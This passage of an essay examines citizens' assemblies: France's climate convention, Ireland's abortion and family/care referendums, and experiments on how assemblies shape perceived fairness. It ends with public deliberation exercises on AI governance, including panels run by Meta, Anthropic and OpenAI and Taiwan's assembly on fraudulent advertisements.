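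Ministers then negotiated the details with industry, lobbyists and the members. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, calculates that the government's bill and decrees took up 10% of the proposals unchanged, modified or weakened 37% and left out 53%. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. They also wanted labels showing the environmental impact of products, but the bill made these depend on an evaluation of trials, according to a table on the convention's website (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021).

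Parliament passed the law in July 2021. The government's own assessment found that it would achieve between half and two-thirds of the target, and its independent climate advisers considered even that estimate too optimistic. The referendum on the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the text. When the members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10, but they gave citizens' assemblies in general 7.6 for their ability to improve democracy.

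The law provoked no revolt at the time, but the government had already removed many of the boldest measures and left the carbon tax frozen. The law also required every urban area of more than 150,000 people to create zones restricting older, more polluting vehicles. In 2025, after a campaign that presented these zones as an attack on the poor, the National Assembly voted to abolish them. Few people defended the zones by pointing out that 150 ordinary citizens had inspired the law.

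France has continued to use citizens' assemblies. The CESE, the advisory council that hosted the convention, held a second one, on the end of life, in 2023 and has since organised a third.

### Two Irish referendums

Ireland has had more success, mainly because it must hold a referendum to change its constitution. An assembly of 99 citizens considered the near-total ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of its members voted to allow abortion regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government published an outline of the law it would introduce if voters removed the ban. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove it. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls the similarity of the two majorities striking.

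Two later proposals came from a Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, which made 45 recommendations in June 2021. One would have widened the constitution's definition of the family beyond marriage, and the other would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care. Voters rejected both on 8 March 2024.

| | Abortion, 2018 | Family, 2024 | Care, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
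| Voted yes | 66% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
| Turnout | 64% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| How the assembly met | In person | Online | Online |
| Wording on the ballot | Close to what the assembly and committee wanted | The government's own | The government's own |

Democracy International notes that most forecasts had both proposals passing. The government had departed from the suggestions of the assembly and a parliamentary committee. The assembly wanted the state to have a duty to support carers, including those outside the home, but under the government's text the state would only "strive" to support care within families. CIVICUS adds that the family amendment left "durable relationships" undefined. Mary Lou McDonald, leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, had backed a yes vote but said afterwards that there was "little point" in having an assembly if the government ignored it (VOA).

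The campaign was also short. The *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), by Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, records that parliament passed the bills on 24 January, only 44 days before the vote. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* cites the political scientist Jane Suiter, who thinks the date was chosen hastily, and reports that the online assembly had attracted too little attention. In *Post referendum reflections*, Gallagher (2024) observes that many yes campaigners "virtually held their noses", while the conviction was all on the no side. In a poll of 1,528 people, those who voted no blamed unclear wording and also mentioned distrust of the government (Kenny, 2024, *Poll*).

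The 2024 votes are therefore a poor test of whether the public would have accepted the assembly's own proposals, but they suggest that a government can't rely on an assembly's authority to win support for a text the assembly did not write. The abortion result also needs careful interpretation, because polls had found large majorities for some liberalisation before the assembly met. The assembly may have done more to convince nervous politicians than to change voters' minds.

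### How the wider public reacts

Researchers have used invented news stories to separate the effect of an assembly from everything else that happens in a campaign. In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 Irish people whether they wanted a universal basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read that the country had decided the opposite of what they wanted. In some versions, parliament or a referendum had decided alone. In others, an assembly had first made a recommendation, which the final decision either followed or overturned.

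Van Dijk and Lefevere asked 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, to read about a government spending €10 million on transport. Some read that ministers had chosen two measures themselves. Others read that 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures, and that the government had adopted both, one or neither.

| Effect of involving an assembly | Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) | Flanders (scale of 1 to 7) |
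|---|---|---|
| Fairness, if the government or voters follow it | +0.96 | +0.64 |
| Fairness, if they do not | +0.45 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance of the decision, if they follow it | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Acceptance of the decision, if they do not | No clear change | −0.53 |

In both experiments, people thought a decision was fairer when it followed an assembly's advice. The Irish result is more impressive because the assembly and the final decision had both gone against those respondents, yet they still rated the process as fairer than one without an assembly.

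The experiments found different effects when a government ignores the advice. In Flanders it did harm, and trust in the Flemish government also fell by about a quarter of a point, while in Ireland it did no harm. The Irish have seen several real assemblies and know that politicians do not always follow them, so they may have expected less. The Flemish participants were survey panel volunteers, more educated and more interested in politics than the population, and may have been quicker to notice that the advice was ignored.

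Governments often follow only part of an assembly's advice. In Flanders, adopting one of the two measures lowered the various ratings by 0.15 to 0.32 points compared with having no assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD count of 55 assemblies and similar bodies, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. If the Flemish effects applied to those cases, and partial adoption lowered perceived fairness by 0.32 points, the average change would be (0.4 × 0.64) − (0.5 × 0.32) − (0.1 × 0.64), a gain of about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. If partial adoption lowered it by 0.15 points, the gain would be 0.12. A study of 39 Spanish cases found full adoption in only about 10% and partial adoption in about 80%, which would turn the gain into a loss of 0.12 to 0.26. These rough estimates suggest that a government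 unsure whether it will follow an assembly has little to gain by calling one.

In the Irish experiment, referendums did more for legitimacy than assemblies did. People on the losing side rated the process about 1.5 points fairer when voters made the final decision than when parliament did. Holding an assembly helped about equally whether voters or parliament decided, and mostly among people with little trust in politicians.

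Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, asked 2,039 Germans to choose between pairs of hypothetical assemblies that differed in nine ways. People preferred large assemblies that were chosen by lot, reached a clear majority and gave advice rather than making binding decisions. Those who were unhappy with politics objected less to binding decisions but did not favour them. An assembly was 6.5 percentage points more likely to win support if it reached the conclusion the respondent already favoured, one of the largest effects in the experiment. An assembly that recommends an unpopular rule is therefore likely to be trusted less by the rule's opponents, whose trust it needs.

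In all three experiments, participants gave their opinion immediately after learning about an assembly. *Mini-publics and the public* points out that such studies cannot fully show what will happen once news of an assembly reaches a messy public debate.

### What assemblies struggle to do

Many people never hear of an assembly. In surveys of about 1,000 people each, Giraudet and colleagues found that 22% of the French knew of the climate convention in spring 2020 and 42% that autumn, after months of national coverage. If an assembly raises the sense of fairness by 0.64 points among the 42% who know of it, the average rise across the country is 0.27. Awareness was higher in Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters knew of the assembly that discussed abortion.

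People who have heard of an assembly may also doubt it. In the autumn, 74% of French people who knew of the convention doubted that its members represented the country. Yet more than 65% of all respondents supported each proposal that the survey suggested for a referendum. The members may have missed their best chance of a public mandate when they voted against holding more referendums.

Whoever organises an assembly also shapes its conclusions. In France, a committee appointed by the government's nominees divided the work into five themes, all about how people use energy, which left nuclear power largely out of the discussion. The committee also chose most of the speakers. Courant reports that an official from the environment ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole convention, while a think tank that favours shrinking the economy had five minutes. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes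 the more basic argument that people who did not attend cannot know whether the members share their interests, so she thinks asking them to accept the result amounts to "blind deference".

For a government that fears a revolt, the most serious weakness of a citizens' assembly is that it cannot make commitments on behalf of the people who stand to lose. Denmark's farm lobby signed the agreement on the farm carbon tax and would have looked unreliable if it had then organized tractor protests in Copenhagen. A farmer chosen by lot represents no one else and leaves when the assembly ends. The lobbies that oppose the assembly's recommendations remain, as members of the French citizens' assembly discovered when the drafting began. AIDS activists, by contrast, kept their influence over drug trials because they kept coming to the meetings.

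Few assemblies seem to have overcome these problems in climate policy. One paper in Pfeffer's (2026) dissertation, *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, is titled *Citizens' assemblies can lead to more ambitious climate policy, but it's been rare*.

### Public deliberation on AI

Panels on AI have mostly been smaller than the French convention, and most had no formal link to a legislature. In November 2023, while governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit, the British campaign group Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the debates around it. The panel asked for a global body to govern AI and training to help workers adapt. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to reply.

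Belgium went further during its presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, when it invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing AI. They produced a general vision of how Europe should use the technology. But the panel finished after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March, too late to affect the law.

AI companies have run larger exercises. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for online discussions about chatbots. Participants generally accepted that a chatbot could seem human or draw on a user's past conversations, as long as it told people. Meta chose the topic and kept the right to decide how to use the answers.

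Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried something closer to writing rules that year, asking about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result, which overlapped by about half with the company's own principles. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. This was a real but small change to company policy, and it required almost nothing of Anthropic. The participants had voted online without hearing from experts or meeting one another, so this was not an assembly in the usual sense.

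OpenAI paid for ten experiments in public input in 2023. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, and revised some of its published guidelines where respondents disagreed with them. OpenAI too decided which suggestions to accept.

Taiwan offers the clearest link between an assembly and a law. Criminals there were using faked videos of celebrities to advertise bogus investments on social media. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers. They met online for a day in small groups and broadly agreed that platforms should have to verify who pays for advertisements and share the liability for fraudulent ones they let through. That July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties. Audrey Tang, the minister who organised the assembly, credits it with helping to bring about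 the law. The government was already under pressure over rising fraud and might have passed much the same law without the assembly.

The Taiwanese question was unusually easy to agree on. Many people had seen the fake advertisements or knew someone who had lost money to them, and the cost of the remedy fell on a few large platforms. An assembly considering rules against a catastrophe that has never happened would have to weigh a danger its members could not have experienced, and rely much more on the experts the organisers chose.
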